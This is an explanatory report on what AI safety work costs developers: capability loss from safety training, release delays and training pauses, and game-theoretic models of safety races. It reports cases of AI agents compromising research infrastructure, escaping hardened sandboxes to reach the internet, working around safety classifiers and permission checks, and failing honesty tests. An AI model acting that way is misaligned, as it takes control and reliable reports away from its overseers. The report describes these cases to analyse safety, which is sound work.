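Safety training, unlike filters, changes the model itself. Researchers have been measuring the resulting loss of ability, called the alignment tax, since 2021. That year, Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic used a long prompt of sample conversations to steer models of up to 52 billion parameters towards helpful, honest and harmless answers (*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*). The prompt did not reduce the large models' performance.

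*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, a 2022 paper by Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, reported a clearer loss. The researchers asked people to rank a model's answers, then used reinforcement learning to make GPT-3 produce more of the kind that people preferred. The model got worse at several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing some of the original pretraining into the reinforcement learning greatly reduced these declines. This combined stage used less than 2% of the computing needed to train GPT-3 in the first place.

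The same year, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the effect on ability depended on model size. Small models lost a good deal of ability, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved on tests without worked examples and held steady on tests with them.

In *Safety Tax* (2025), Tiansheng Huang and colleagues measured how safety training affects reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They took models that already reasoned well and trained them further on harmful requests paired with safe responses. When each response was a single short thought and a refusal, the training almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered average accuracy on mathematics and science tests by about 31%. When the responses included fuller reasoning,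 accuracy fell by about 7%, but harmful answers fell only by half.

Better methods have since reduced the loss. In *STAR-1*, Zijun Wang and colleagues chose 1,000 training examples containing careful reasoning about safety rules. Training on them raised safety scores by an average of 40% and lowered reasoning scores by 1.1%. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Yihao Xue and Baharan Mirzasoleiman preserved most of the model's reasoning ability by training a small add-on instead of changing all the model's parameters.

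So the loss of usefulness depends heavily on how developers do the training. It is harder to say how much frontier models lose, because these academic teams worked with much smaller models and added safety training at the end, whereas a frontier developer can train for safety and reasoning together. Comparing Fable with Mythos doesn't help either, since both had the same safety training.

Safety training now seems to cause few false refusals in Anthropic's models. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics and that Opus 5's rate of such refusals was among the lowest of any recent model. The separate classifiers caused most of the wrongful blocks described above.

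### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced that it had deliberately reduced the hacking skills of its new open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing the weights (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had removed cyberattack material from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%.

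The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. But the previous model had scored only 33%, so Moonshot gave up 9.5 points of a 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth. An attacker who switches to the new model still gets a far better hacking tool.

General coding ability doesn't appear to have suffered much. Moonshot says the model rivals the best American ones at coding. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) notes that Moonshot's launch post reports 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, higher than the 60.9% Anthropic reported for Mythos 5.1. Each company ran its own tests, so small differences mean little.

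A high score doesn't rule out a loss, because Moonshot also used much more reinforcement learning than before, across hundreds of kinds of task, and the extra training could have more than made up for any damage. Giving the same coding tests to the version that scored 90.5% at hacking would show whether there was a loss. A large one would be surprising, though, because the model kept most of its hacking skill, much of which consists of understanding code.

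Maier explains that the model has the same base as its predecessor and differs mainly in its later training. Moonshot therefore probably removed the material only from that later training, leaving whatever the base had already learned. This is cheaper than repeating pretraining and less likely to harm other skills, but someone with the weights can more easily train the hacking ability back in.

### When safety training improves the product

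Customers also want some of what developers call safety. In OpenAI's 2022 experiment, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. That training caused the alignment tax, but it also made the model much more useful.

This matters more with agents, which can delete files or send messages. A customer gains nothing from an agent that finishes a task by ignoring a limit the customer set. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints, invent inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task. It also found the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, though in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Even Bianco accepts that guardrails may be welcome to control agents.

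A comparison between generations can't show how much of this improvement came from safety training and how much from greater ability. The benefit also doesn't extend to every safeguard. A company has a reason to pay for an agent that stays within its permissions, because this avoids damage to the company's own systems. But a biologist whose question the weapons filter blocks gets only the same protection as everyone else in return.

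## How much delay have safety problems caused, and what did it cost?

Delaying a release keeps a model from everyone who would have used it, so it affects far more people than a false refusal, which denies one customer one answer. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI twice paused training over safety problems and shelved a model it had planned to release. A few months earlier, Anthropic had kept its strongest model from the general public. The dates of these delays are fairly well documented, but their cost has to be estimated, mostly from company revenue.

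### OpenAI's two pauses in training

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down its container service, which training tasks depended on, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that the company restored the service with significant extra restrictions, and that research teams had to rework their projects to fit them. OpenAI reviewed the affected work item by item to decide what could safely resume.

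Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customers' products continued during OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning. OpenAI still launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after finding that the model might have Critical hacking ability.

OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer to see how models behaved in smaller runs and whether its safeguards worked. The run was still on hold on 18 August.

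In September, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, this time for 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) does not mention the large run from August, so it is unclear whether that run has started. If OpenAI delayed that run until 1 October, the wait was at least 44 days.

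OpenAI used the September pause to cut its training environment off from the internet, then had teams of AI agents try to break out. The agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that should have been isolated, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. They also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, that could have let attackers run their own code on other companies' systems. Updated versions of Brotli have since been released, so everyone who uses it got some of the benefit of a pause that OpenAI paid for.

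### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but announced on 28 September that it was holding the model back. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI had to balance the model's increased persistence in completing tasks against unauthorised behaviour. The model also failed honesty tests, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026).

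The next Astra model, GPT-6.2, came out on 17 November. Customers waited between 17 and 47 extra days for a new top model, depending on when in October OpenAI would have launched GPT-6.1 Astra.

Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, and OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra between the two Astra launches. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost. GPT-6.1 Astra probably fell between the two, so customers missed part of that improvement for a few weeks.

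Some of this delay would probably have happened even at a company that cared only about sales, because customers also want a model that keeps within its permissions. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, compared GPT-6.1 Astra to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Time spent fixing a car's brakes would normally count as part of developing the car rather than as an added burden on the carmaker.

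The extra weeks did not guarantee a good reception either. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that early testers found GPT-6.2 got stuck in unproductive loops and stopped before finishing tasks. OpenAI believes some of these testers missed its last-minute improvements.

### Claude Mythos Preview and earlier cases

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Those organisations used it to secure their own software. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with safeguards. Other customers waited 40 to 69 days for a model of this class, depending on the date of the April announcement. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that Mythos was about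 seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

Developers have held models back for safety reasons. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the largest version until November because it feared misuse. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to the company's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic did not release Claude to the public until March 2023. In July 2025, Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight models, due the following week, to allow for more safety tests, and they came out about three weeks late.

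| What the developer held back | Developer | Period | Length | Planned release date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest version of GPT-2 | OpenAI | February to November 2019 | Almost 9 months | Unknown |
| First version of Claude | Anthropic | Spring 2022 to March 2023 | 9 to 12 months | Unknown |
| Open-weight models | OpenAI | July to August 2025 | About 3 weeks | Mid-July |
| Mythos-class model for general use | Anthropic | April to June 2026 | 40 to 69 days | Unknown |
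| Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | OpenAI | Summer 2026 | 2 weeks | Does not apply |
| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | OpenAI | From August 2026 or earlier | Unknown; at least 44 days if it lasted until 1 October | Does not apply |
| Training of the most capable models | OpenAI | September 2026 | 11 days | Does not apply |
| New top model (GPT-6.1 Astra, replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra) | OpenAI | October to November 2026 | 17 to 47 days | October |

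Only two of the five delayed releases had a known planned date. For the other three, the developer might have spent some of the wait on ordinary product work even without safety concerns, so the full wait is an upper limit on the delay that safety caused.

The release delay caused by a pause in training is even harder to estimate. If a pause takes two weeks out of a model's reinforcement learning, the developer can release the model two weeks late, release it on time but less capable, or use more chips afterwards to catch up.

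### Where the computing power went

OpenAI complained of "great cost and delays", but its data on how it allocated GPUs, the chips that train models, suggest that it moved most of the affected computing to other models. On 7 August it restricted Astra to higher-security research environments. Over the following week, the computing allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

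A 17.2% rise in other models' use of computing could offset most of a 59.2% fall in Astra-class models' use because the other models were already using nearly three times as much. Suppose Astra-class models used 100 units of computing before the restrictions. They lost 59.2 units, and other models gained 85% of that, or 50.3 units. If 50.3 units was a 17.2% increase, the other models must have started with about 293.

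| Models | Units before | Units after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class | 100 | 41 | −59.2% |
| All others | 293 | 343 | +17.2% |
| **Total** | **393** | **384** | **−2.3%** |

Researchers therefore found other uses for nearly all the chips. The computing had "moved rather than stopped", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

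The loss of research may have been much larger than 2.3%. OpenAI presumably gave those chips to Astra in the first place because it considered that the best use for them. If a unit of computing is worth a fraction *f* as much on another model as on Astra, the loss in Astra-equivalent units is

59.2 − 50.3 × *f*

If the other work was just as valuable (*f* = 1), OpenAI lost 8.9 units, or 2.3% of the total. The loss was 34 units, or 8.7%, if the other work was half as valuable, and 15.1% if it was worthless. OpenAI published nothing that would let outsiders work out *f*.

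The 59.2% fall in August also excludes an earlier decline. OpenAI reports a "sharp decline" in computing for reinforcement learning after it shut down the container service on 20 July, but gives no figure for it. Most of the Astra-class computing between 20 July and 6 August went to testing the new safety and security measures, so part of the August fall may reflect the end of those tests.

The data also exclude the time engineers spent securing the research systems and moving Astra projects onto them, starting with safety and alignment work. Eleven days after the restrictions began, a significant number of Astra projects were still waiting. OpenAI's two accounts are therefore compatible, because the chips stayed in use while engineers lost weeks of other work and Astra projects fell behind.

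OpenAI also reports that its researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since it began counting in January 2025. That makes a general collapse of research unlikely. But the count may have risen because the company had more computing power than in 2025, and because researchers who couldn't start one large Astra experiment ran several small ones on other models.

### What a two-week delay costs

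Anthropic's revenue can help estimate the cost of a delay. It earned $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, 47% more than in the second, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). That is about $185 million a day, or $2.6 billion every two weeks. A late release would cost much less than that, because customers would keep paying for the existing models.

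A low estimate assumes that the company loses only the extra sales the new model would have brought in during those two weeks. If the model would have added 5% to revenue (an assumption, since developers don't publish this), the loss is

$17 billion × 5% × 14/92 = $129 million

Each additional percentage point would add $26 million.

A high estimate assumes that all growth depends on new models, so that a late release pushes the company's whole growth curve back. If revenue in a 92-day quarter is *R*, growth per quarter is *g* and the delay is *d* days, the revenue lost in that quarter is

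*R* × [1 − (1 + *g*)^(−*d*/92)]

If *R* is $17 billion, *g* is 0.47 and *d* is 14, revenue would be 5.7% lower throughout the quarter, a loss of $968 million.

| Cost of a two-week delay | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lost revenue | $129 million | $968 million |
| Lost gross profit, at an assumed margin of 80% | $103 million | $774 million |
| Lost revenue per day of delay | $9 million | $69 million |

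In the invented example at the start of this report, a day's delay cost $4 million, which is too low for a company of Anthropic's present size. Even at $9 million, a day's delay costs more than the estimated $6.25 million for testing a model thoroughly. A developer could therefore double its testing budget and still save money if doing so brought the release forward by one day.

The high estimate probably overstates the loss, because revenue also grows when a company opens data centres, hires sales staff or finds new customers for old models. But the loss could still be higher. If growth continued at 47% and the company never made up the lost time, it would lose another $1.4 billion in the next quarter. It could also permanently lose customers to a rival. However, growth this fast seldom lasts, and Anthropic's had already fallen from 144% in the second quarter. As growth slows, a two-week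 lag costs less.

Slower-growing companies lose less from the same delay. OpenAI's revenue grew by 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, according to media reports cited by Liu. The high method gives a loss of about $170 million for a two-week delay, and $200 million to $550 million for the 17 to 47 days that customers waited for a new Astra model. Both estimates use revenue from before the summer and assume that the late model caused all of OpenAI's growth. Even $550 million would have been small compared with OpenAI's second-quarter operating loss of $12.3 billion.

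A company that has run out of computing power may lose very little by delaying a model that needs a lot of it, because it is already turning customers away and couldn't sell much more. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much capacity, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. The company could lose more by delaying a more efficient model, since releasing it earlier could free chips for customers who are waiting. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, needs fewer output tokens for demanding tasks, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

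### How quickly rivals catch up

Neither estimate includes what a developer loses when a rival catches up. Zhao reports a Barclays estimate that Western companies behind the frontier usually take 35 to 40 days to match a leading model. By that estimate, a two-week delay uses up 35% to 40% of the developer's lead. OpenAI's two pauses total 25 days, which would have used up 63% to 71% of such a lead if both had delayed the same release while rivals kept working.

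The wait for a general release of a Mythos-class model lasted at least as long as the lead of 35 to 40 days. That figure is only a rough average, because Zhao does not say which models or tests Barclays compared. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, which suggests that a lead can last much longer in one skill than in general performance. Matching a model on tests is also quicker than winning over its users, who may have built their own software around it.

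Barclays expects Google and Meta to benefit if OpenAI and another leading company slow their releases. It is less worried about open-weight models, which it expects to fall further behind if leading developers restrict distillation.

### Have cautious developers lost customers?

Revenue figures do not show customers leaving developers that hold models back. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026, to more than $11.5 billion, although it kept Mythos Preview from most customers for much of the quarter. That was 63% of the about $18.2 billion that Anthropic and OpenAI took in together, assuming the two companies count revenue the same way.

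These figures show that a company can grow quickly without immediately releasing its strongest model, though we can't tell from them how fast Anthropic would have grown if it had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. Over a longer period, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue even though it may have given up the chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot by waiting in 2022.

OpenAI's growth slowed in the second quarter, which disappointed investors, but the pauses can't explain the slowdown. The quarter ended in June, before the break-in at Hugging Face and before either pause. Any effect of the pauses on sales would appear in later quarters, after the postponed models were due.

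Some evidence suggests that business customers care about safety. The investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 600 US technology buyers for *2024: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*. Asked why they moved to a new model, 46% mentioned security and safety, 44% price and 42% performance. These percentages are too close to rank with confidence, and "security and safety" includes ordinary worries about leaked company data. Buyers who chose that answer may not have wanted protection against biological weapons, let alone been willing to wait longer for it.

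The same survey found that Anthropic's share of the business market had risen from 12% to 24% in a year, while OpenAI's had fallen from 50% to 34%. By late 2025, Menlo, an investor in Anthropic, put Anthropic at 40% and OpenAI at 27%. Menlo's 2024 report links some of the early gains to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best models available. Customers may have chosen Anthropic for its models' coding ability, with little thought for its safety policies.

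Altman said in September that OpenAI's shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence that US companies are developing AI responsibly, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). If he is right, much of the benefit goes to the whole industry, including rivals that did not pause.

The effect of caution on sales is hard to isolate because so much else changes at the same time. In September 2026 alone, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, stopped accepting new Pro subscribers, paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. If its subscriber numbers stalled that month, the chip shortage would be a more obvious explanation than the pause. The cause of Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter is just as unclear. Fable 5's false refusals may have put some customers off, but the company was also much larger by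 then, and growth rates usually fall as companies grow.

Customers may also react to the incident that led to a delay rather than the delay itself. Barclays compares OpenAI's situation with that of Meta in 2018, when a privacy scandal led the company to hire tens of thousands of people for security and compliance. Meta's share price relative to expected earnings fell by about 40% from peak to trough. Investors were responding to both the scandal and the cost of dealing with it, and we can't tell from the share price how much each contributed to the fall.

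Outsiders can't be sure that safety was the reason for a delay. Liu quotes online sceptics who suspected that companies might start blaming safety whenever a training run went badly. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but told the Science Media Centre that outsiders need a way to find out how companies reach such decisions. Without one, a list of safety delays may include delays that had other causes and omit releases that companies quietly postponed for safety reasons.

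Developers could answer much of this question from their own records. A company could compare customers whose contracts came up for renewal during a delay with similar customers whose contracts came up just before it, and ask those who left where they went. If a larger share of the first group switched to a rival with a newer model, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of the share of customers lost because of the delay.

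## When does competition make safety a disadvantage?

A developer's loss of market position depends on its rivals as well as its own delays. The usual argument that competition makes safety a disadvantage starts from three premises. The people and chips a company devotes to safety can't also speed up its development. The first company to arrive gains far more than the second. And an accident harms everyone, including companies that were careful. A company that cuts safety therefore gets the full benefit of a better chance of winning but bears only part of the added risk. If every company reasons this way, they all cut safety, none of them gets ahead, and everyone faces a higher risk.

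### A race between two firms

In this example with invented numbers, two firms are competing to lead a market. The leader will earn $10 billion and the other firm nothing. Each firm either does all its safety work or cuts it to move faster. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one cuts safety, it has an 80% chance. Each firm that cuts safety adds 20 percentage points to the probability of a serious accident, which would cost each firm $10 billion, whoever caused it.

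The table shows what each firm can expect to earn, in billions of dollars, after subtracting the expected cost of an accident.

| | B does full safety work | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A does full safety work** | A: 5, B: 5 | A: 0, B: 6 |
| **A cuts safety** | A: 6, B: 0 | A: 1, B: 1 |

If B does its safety work, A earns $6 billion by cutting its own and $5 billion by not cutting. If B cuts, A earns $1 billion by cutting and nothing by not cutting. Each developer therefore gains $1 billion by cutting, whatever the other does. Both cut and expect $1 billion each, although they would have earned $5 billion each if both had done the safety work.

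A firm in this position cuts safety whenever

*g* × *P* > *a* × *H*

where *g* is the increase in its chance of winning (0.3), *P* is the gap between what the winner and the loser earn (10), *a* is the added probability of an accident (0.2) and *H* is the firm's own loss if one happens (10). The left side is 3 and the right side is 2.

### What reverses the result

Changing one assumption at a time shows how fragile the result is. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

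| Assumption | Gain from a better chance of winning | Expected cost of cutting safety | Net gain from cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| The leader earns 5 instead of 10 | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| The leader earns 10, but the other firm earns 6 | 1.2 | 2 | −0.8 |
| A careless firm pays for both firms' losses | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Buyers pay a careful firm 1.5 extra | 3 | 3.5 | −0.5 |

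Firms stop cutting safety once the gap between first and second place falls below about $6.7 billion, so even a large market won't cause a race if the runner-up also does well. How large the gap is in AI is uncertain. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives several reasons to expect a large one. A company with more users gets more data for improving its models, and a company with better models can use them to program the next ones. Customers also find it hard to switch once a system has learned their habits. However, Barclays estimates that Western rivals match a leading model within 35 to 40 days, which suggests a smaller gap.

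Liability reverses the result if a careless firm has to bear more than $15 billion of the $20 billion in losses. But a firm can't pay more than it has. If a $10 billion loss would bankrupt it, its expected cost is still $2 billion, so it cuts safety however large the court's award. This matters most for catastrophes, where the harm to the public could exceed the value of any company.

Competition favours a careful firm if buyers will pay it over $1 billion extra and can recognise that it is careful. If only half of them can, a premium of $1.5 billion brings in $0.75 billion, which is less than the firm needs. Customers value an agent that keeps within its permissions more than a weapons filter, so competition can reward a developer for the first kind of safety work and penalise it for the second.

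If cutting safety added more than 30 percentage points to the probability of an accident, each firm would keep its safety measures out of self-interest. Firms fall into the trap when they believe the danger is moderate, whether or not they are right.

### More firms and closer races

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman turned the argument into a formal model in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). Each team has a given level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, and that team's safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster. Teams may feel enmity, *e*, towards each other. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

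When two teams know each other's abilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader chose a higher level, the other team would prefer to cut its own safety and overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can also increase the danger. Better information about ability can too, because teams that know the race is close have the most to gain by cutting safety.

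In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. The firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, if more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

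Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size. Above that size, they expect to lose from achieving it but keep racing. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it was in the market, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

The two-firm example can produce the same outcome. Suppose an accident costs each firm $14 billion instead of $10 billion. Each firm still does better by cutting safety, because the $3 billion it gains exceeds the $2.8 billion added to its expected accident losses. If both firms cut safety, each expects to lose $0.6 billion. But a firm that left the market while its rival kept cutting safety would expect to lose $2.8 billion.

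Giving each firm more computing power always makes the technology arrive sooner, but in a market below the critical size it also lowers the risk of catastrophe, because firms put some of the extra resources into safety. Restricting chips could therefore make such a market more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see potential benefits in mergers, in a cautious publicly funded project, and in a firm that can credibly commit to going slowly, since its rivals should slow down in response.

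### How much one company can achieve alone

A rival's response may be small. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies during a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Gan assumes that at full speed the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe, figures taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Because the results depend on these assumptions, the differences between the rows below are more informative than the values themselves.

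| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One company slows to 0.06% by itself | 35% at its two rivals | Differs by company | 57% |
| A common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Companies choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
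| A common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A company that slows down alone nearly stops capability research but achieves only 27% of the risk reduction that a shared rule would bring. Under different assumptions about the prize, a small slowdown by one company could make its rivals speed up.

Gan also calculates how much a further month of delay must reduce risk before a company will accept it. Risk is measured as cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when that probability is small. Under a common rule, a further month is worthwhile if it lowers cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points. A racing company requires a reduction of 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 compensate for waiting, 0.5 arise because the company counts only a third of the danger it creates, and about 7.5 reflect the lost chance of winning.

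That last number is less informative than it seems, because Gan set the value of arriving early so that racing companies would choose to spend 50% on research. The result also depends on the assumed probability of catastrophe at full speed. If that probability is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 44% of the extra risk from racing instead of 65%, averaged over two ways of doing the calculation. Nobody knows whether research would still advance on 0.06% of a company's computing power, as the equations assume.

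In the same model, greater safety lets companies go faster, which partly offsets the benefit of safety measures. Raising every company's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, but the companies also increase capability research from 50% to 75%, which cuts the share left for customers from 45% to nothing.

If every company published its capability findings immediately, competition would disappear because none could get ahead. Each company would then bear all the danger its research added, and would slow to the pace a common rule would set. Real companies publish late and selectively, and foreign rivals can read what they publish, so this scenario is more useful for explaining the race than as a policy.

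### Releasing too soon or waiting for a rival

Choi and colleagues model two firms, each with a product that may be unsafe. In the first period, each firm can release its product, which reveals whether it is safe, or run a private test that gives an imperfect answer. An early release wins a larger share of the market, but if the product turns out to be unsafe, the firm withdraws it and pays for part of the harm. The two products tend to have the same faults, as AI models built by similar methods might.

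Competition can push both firms to release early when they would earn more in total if both waited. This happens even if the private test is perfectly accurate, because testing takes time and the rival may use that time to capture the market. More accurate evaluations alone therefore don't remove the pressure to rush.

Firms are more likely to rush when their products are similar. Releasing first benefits a firm only if both its own product and its rival's are safe, which happens more often when the products are similar. In some cases, each firm does what it expects the other to do, so both waiting and both rushing are stable outcomes. Choi and colleagues call this rush "FOMO-driven", after the "fear of missing out".

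Competition can also make firms wait too long. If private tests are poor and the products are similar, a firm can learn whether its own product is safe by watching what happens to its rival's. Each firm then prefers the other to go first, and caution becomes a competitive advantage. As the probability that the products are unsafe rises, firms go from releasing too early to waiting too long. When that probability is high enough, neither firm would release early even if they decided together.

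Choi and colleagues also show that making a firm pay for all the harm it causes can make it too cautious, because it doesn't receive all the benefits of its product. If customers gain $3 for every $1 of profit, a firm with no competitors makes the best choice for society when it pays for a quarter of the total harm. With two firms, the right level of liability makes their joint interests match society's, but they may still rush to beat each other.

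Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can recall an unsafe product and so prevent any further harm. A developer can't recall an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so releasing one too early is more dangerous than their analysis implies.

### Taking computing power from customers or from research

A company that wants to do more safety research can keep up with its competitors by using computing power that would otherwise serve customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares this with taking the computing power from capability research. The company again starts with 50% of its computing power on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers.

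If a company takes computing power for safety research from its customers, new models aren't delayed, but customers get less service. If it takes that power from capability research, safety researchers have more time before models reach each new level of ability. But better models arrive later, and the company must wait longer before it can stop capability research and give that computing power to customers.

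If customers could use more than 63.5% of the company's computing power once the research is finished, the company loses less by taking the extra from customers. Below that level, capability research should contribute too. According to Anthropic's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of its spending on computing was for uses other than serving paying customers. In Gan's model, a company with that much research computing loses little time by giving some up, which favours taking at least some of the extra from research.

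In the main example, Gan allows customers to lose 11.5% of the value of their service during the takeoff period. If the shares of computing power are held constant, this is enough to raise safety research from 5% to about 15%, while the customers' share falls from 45% to 35%. Doing more of the safety research early lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. Cutting capability research as well would lower the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

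This model has only one company. It represents competition from rivals as a 12-month limit on delay, and a regulator enforces the allocation. In a real market, a company that took computing power from its customers would keep its technical lead but might lose sales to a rival that hadn't. Taking it from research instead would keep customers for now but risk losing the lead. A company short of revenue will probably find it harder to take computing power from customers than a company short of time will.

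### An experiment with 338 people

Economists have written many models of AI races, but there is little direct evidence of how people behave in a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment with 338 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They were matched in pairs, and each person played a company developing a technology.

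In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 rather than 1 against a Safe opponent and 2 rather than 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players didn't know when it would end. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, which were shared if players tied.

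A winner could lose everything in a setback. The probability of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, choosing Unsafe once in nine rounds gave a setback risk of under 7%. Against an opponent who always chose Safe, a player who did this would win the whole prize and raise their expected total from 59 points to about 103.

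Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The findings below come from exploratory analysis the researchers did afterwards, so they need confirmation.

- **The opponent's last choice.** Among players who were level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. An effect of that size would turn a 50% chance into 65%.
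- **Position in the race.** When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%. The result only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.048). In a version of the analysis that left out players' first-round choices, the reduction was 21% and could have been chance.

The effect of position also depended on a player's own last move. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates imply that each additional step ahead raised the odds of choosing Unsafe again by about 19%. The title's claim about falling behind therefore has weaker support than the finding that people respond to their opponents.

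The experiment can't show that competition made people less careful, because it had no comparison group of players without a competitor. It also left out harm to anyone except the player who took the risk, and harm to others is central to the argument about AI. Companies have boards, lawyers, customers and years in which to build a reputation, while these players made a handful of quick decisions for small sums. The tendency to respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks probably carries over to companies, since their managers also watch competitors, but the size of the effect there is unknown.

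### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Developers have written similar responses into their own rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to lower its requirements if a rival releases a model with dangerous abilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

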